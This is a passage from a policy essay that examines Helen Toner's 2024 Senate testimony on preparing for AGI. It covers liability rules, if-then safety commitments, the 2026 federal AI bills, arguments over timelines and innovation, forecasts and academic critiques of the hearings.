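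But courts would have no agreed standard for deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model caused their loss. And a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it offers little protection against the disasters Toner feared most, which could cost more than any company could pay.

Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a new federal right to sue over them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Courts know product liability law well from cases about cars and medicines, but they would still have to decide what makes a chatbot defective.

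### Oversight that can be stepped up

Toner regarded the six measures as groundwork. She also asked Congress to develop stronger oversight that it could introduce "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly" as AI advanced, and she pointed to if-then commitments as a template. In these, a developer promises to apply specified safeguards once a model has a specified dangerous capability. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must secure it against theft and block that use before release. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule.

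Toner's examples of if-then commitments, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were all voluntary, so each company can change both the condition and the response it promised. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is close to Harris's joke about the bear, and it is a good reason to make the promised responses a legal requirement.

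*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that now try to do something like that. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and, unlike Toner's six measures, let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on the licensed verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
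- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent verifiers, but developers of advanced models would need a licence before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and could require human oversight of AI research.

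SAFE is the strongest of the three, and the only one with formal backing from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The wait would be shorter if Toner's groundwork had been done, because an agency that had been collecting reports and hiring testers since 2024 would have much less to build.

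None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a real change. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year federal override (preemption) of state rules on how companies develop AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that clause would make it do more harm than good. A Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

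Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Harris had warned the subcommittee about this stage of the process, saying that in California he had watched lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to replace each "shall" in a bill with "may".

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then, including S. 1792, will lapse, and someone would have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

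## Acting before AGI's arrival date is known, and how the hearing was received

### The argument from uncertainty

Toner said some people inside the AI companies expected AGI in one to three years, while many expected it in 10 or 20 years. She did not know who was right, so she chose measures she thought would be worth having in either case.

This argument can be illustrated with invented numbers, which are not Toner's. Suppose a measure costs society 5 units. If AGI comes soon, the measure is worth 100, because it lets the government see trouble early. If AGI doesn't come soon, it is worth only 3, for the ordinary harms it prevents. At a 10% chance of AGI soon, its expected worth is 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 3 = 12.7, well above the cost. At a 1% chance, it is 1 + 2.97 = 3.97, which is below the cost, so Congress should not adopt the measure. The measure breaks even at about a 2% chance.

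So a person can think AGI soon is very unlikely and still support the measure, depending on its cost. If the measure costs 2, it is worth adopting even if AGI never arrives. If it costs 20, the chance of AGI soon has to be at least 17.5%, and if it costs 50, nearly half. Toner's case therefore depends more on her measures having low costs than on AGI being near. It also depends on the measures working. If companies filed reports that nobody in government acted on, the benefit in the urgent case might be 10 instead of 100, and the break-even chance for the original measure would rise from 2% to 29%.

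These calculations leave out the option of waiting for better evidence before acting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this option is mostly an illusion, because we will probably remain uncertain until the events are happening, when only crude responses are left. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the experts' range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. His argument against waiting applies with some force to Toner's list, since a government can't hire testers or build up an auditing profession in a few weeks.

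### Young science, innovation and China

Toner answered the claim that the science is too young for regulation more sharply in person than in writing. In her paraphrase, the companies admit that they don't know when their systems will be smarter than people or how to stop them causing massive harm, and then add, "So we promise we're being extra, extra safe".

A stronger version of the objection she mocked is that if nobody knows which safety tests work, a law that prescribes one may lock in a bad test. This is a good reason to be wary of detailed technical standards, but not to oppose disclosure or research grants, which a government would use to improve the science.

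The second objection is that regulation slows innovation. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, had told a House hearing six months earlier that Europe's heavy-handed mandates had left it in last place. Toner granted that badly designed rules can slow innovation, but offered credit card fraud as a counterexample. When new rules made banks pay for fraudulent purchases, they developed better card security. This is a good argument for her liability proposal, because whoever pays for a harm has a reason to prevent it. It gives little support to transparency requirements, which add to a company's work but give it little to invent.

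She also argued that rules would raise consumers' trust in AI, which would give companies more revenue to spend on research. Surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. But distrust doesn't seem to have kept customers away. Leach cites a McKinsey figure that around 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose.

Margaret Mitchell gave a more useful example, privacy, which she said researchers found ways to guarantee mathematically once it became a goal. She also said that a law forbidding developers to infer people's gender could backfire, because it might leave them unable to check whether a model discriminates by gender. Mitchell wanted the government to say what developers must demonstrate and let them choose the methods.

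In her written testimony, Toner claimed only that targeted regulation "does not have to slow down U.S. innovation", but in her spoken testimony she said that her six measures "would in no way impede" it. The spoken claim is too strong, because audits take up engineers' time and a liability rule that never delayed a risky product would be pointless. The costs may well be small, but the case for the measures depends on whether they are.

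The third objection is that China would overtake the United States. Hawley had heard it repeatedly from other witnesses and asked Toner to answer it. She called it "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate" and said China was regulating its own AI companies quite heavily while struggling with a weak economy and American export controls on chips. Her written testimony concluded that the Chinese were "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

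Two years later, in December 2026, American companies still have the strongest public models, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind, which is closer than "far from being poised" to overtake them might suggest. Toner's prediction about regulation is still largely untested, because Congress never passed her measures. Ord suggests that by 2035 export controls could have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

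William Saunders answered the China argument by saying that if a foreign government steals an advanced system before anyone understands its dangers, both countries end up in a standoff and everyone loses. On this view, some rules, such as security requirements, would protect the American lead.

### How the panel differed over AGI

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Only Saunders gave a number. He put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, though he thought it would probably take longer, and said that colleagues at OpenAI talked in similar terms. His main evidence that AI was advancing quickly was that OpenAI's newest model had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to gold-medal standard, which was better than he had done as a teenager.

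Mitchell rejected the question. She suspected that AGI was an "inherently problematic" goal, because systems built for specific tasks are easier to test and control. If she is right, Toner's measures miss part of the problem, since they would monitor the race to AGI without addressing whether companies should pursue it.

David Evan Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI's arrival "might not be that important for you". Harris, a sociologist by training, had attended conferences run by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of people working to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He wasn't sure what to make of their fears, but he found that they wanted almost the same policies he wanted for dealing with deepfakes and bias: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content.

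Blumenthal agreed with him, and they were probably right about a first round of legislation. AGI's arrival date matters more for anything that takes time to set up. The regulator proposed in the strongest of the 2026 bills would need 18 months to start work, which is fine if AGI is ten years away but may make the regulator useless if AGI is one year away.

### The forecasts two years on

The shortest estimate Toner reported, one year, ran out in September 2025. The three-year estimate runs until September 2027 and now looks much less odd than it did when she testified.

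METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work with checkable answers. Models did worse where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

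Forecasters have moved their dates closer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had once expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Plenty of doubters remain, and Mowshowitz (2026) gives them a section in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a round-up of revised forecasts.

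Later evidence supports Toner's reliance on what company insiders expected, which looked like a weakness in 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of results, which is a short record. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

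The definition of AGI has not become clearer. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On one benchmark of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. These events seem to strengthen both Mitchell's complaint and Toner's decision not to make any of her measures depend on an official finding that AGI has arrived.

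Toner has become warier of the term "AGI". In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, she mostly wrote "human-level AI" because she thought "AGI" confuses more than it clarifies (Toner, 2025). She recalled that before ChatGPT, the people who wanted to prepare early thought advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, while sceptics saw no sign of it in the next 30. By 2025, as Ord summarises her point, many of the sceptics were themselves saying 10 or 20 years.

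The essay's opening also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. A commenter objected that timelines had shortened only among people in technology circles. The commenter said that someone had recently asked a roomful of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they had laughed. The commenter conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that AI people might not know physics.

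Ord's forecast is cautious by current standards. His middle estimate for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Even at those odds, the invented measure would be worth 22.4 against a cost of 5. People who oppose Toner's measures now have little to gain by arguing about dates, and would do better to show that the measures cost more or achieve less than she said.

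### Senators, the press and Princeton

The senators were friendly. Hawley called Toner's point about China "very important and helpful". Blumenthal adopted her phrase about a light touch in his closing remarks, but warned that "we won't all agree on what a light touch is". He then compared AI rules to drug approval, where a company must prove that a product is safe and effective before selling it, a much stricter requirement than anything on Toner's list.

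Senator John Kennedy was the hardest to win over. He said the American people didn't understand what the witnesses were talking about, "and frankly, many times, neither do I". He first asked how companies would tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, and what good a hidden watermark would do them. Then he asked what a licence would achieve and why existing liability law wasn't enough. To get Congress to act early, Toner needs to persuade legislators like Kennedy, who have not followed the technology and want to know what they would be voting for.

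The press paid most attention to Saunders, whose frightening story was easier to report than Toner's six administrative proposals. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* led with the threat of human-level AI and quoted him on catastrophic harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) led with the need for oversight and his account of weak security at OpenAI.

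The following month TIME ran an essay about the hearing, written by Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute. He thought the testimony "might have broken through" to policymakers who had dismissed AGI as hype, but that hope was premature. Much like Toner, he argued that government transparency and mandatory security would be sensible even without AGI, and that the prospect of AGI makes them more important. He also cited a poll in which 82% of Americans wanted to go slowly with AI, though it came from his own institute, which campaigns on the issue.

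Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a report by someone who had attended the hearing and had worked on whistleblower protections. *How to Conduct AI Oversight* puts those protections first among its recommendations and agrees with Toner that they are needed most while other rules are missing. Toner listed six measures without saying which should come first. The report wrongly credits Harris with the credit card example.

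### Leach's critique of the hearings

The main scholarly response is Rachel Leach's study of the subcommittee's six AI hearings, which covers 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines from the witnesses and senators and grouped them into themes. She was looking for shared assumptions that favour the industry, and found three. Speakers assumed that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving the nation's values and interests.

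Leach illustrates each theme with quotations but doesn't count how often it came up, so a reader can't tell how dominant it was. The quotations she attributes to a specific hearing all come from the first, second, third and fifth, and none from Toner's panel, although the study covers all six hearings.

Parts of the critique still fit Toner. She said, without giving evidence, that AI could raise living standards and help solve global problems. But she said it to explain why the policy choice is hard, whereas Leach objects to people who use future benefits to excuse present harm. On nationalism, Toner accepted that the American lead is worth protecting but denied that this was a reason to avoid regulation. At the previous hearing Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, had warned against copying China's state-driven rules. Toner used the same rules as evidence that regulation would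 not necessarily give China the lead.

The charge that best fits Toner is that she treated smarter-than-human AI as inevitable. She asked how long society has to prepare for it, and none of her six measures would let anyone decide not to build it. Leach criticises Blumenthal for dismissing a pause in development as something that wasn't going to happen. Toner didn't dismiss a pause, but she didn't raise the idea either. She might say that a light-touch list had a better chance in Congress. That is a fair tactical answer, though the list has not passed.

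Leach also criticizes the idea of AGI itself, which she treats as hype. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly traces how OpenAI and other companies made the term central to their marketing. Companies do use AGI to sell themselves, but this part of the critique has held up poorly because the progress since 2024 has been real, and Leach's claim that AI models copy rather than learn does little to explain it. Her warning about industry influence over the rules doesn't depend on that claim.

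### Company leaders ask for rules

Harris told the senators in 2024 that AI companies' chief executives asked for regulation, but their lobbyists tried to "kill or hobble" every bill. He joked that the lobbyists might be automated and running an old version of their operating system. He attached a collection of the executives' quotations to his testimony.

By late 2026 the executives were asking for much more. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but his plan is much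 stricter than the measures Toner felt she had to describe as light-touch.

It is hard to keep arguing that regulation is premature when the people building the technology are asking for it. They may still fight over the details, and the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker than the main House proposal. Blumenthal had complained at the hearing that technology companies always favour regulation, "just not that regulation". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Toner's argument from uncertainty doesn't address that objection, which is about who writes the rules rather than when they are written.
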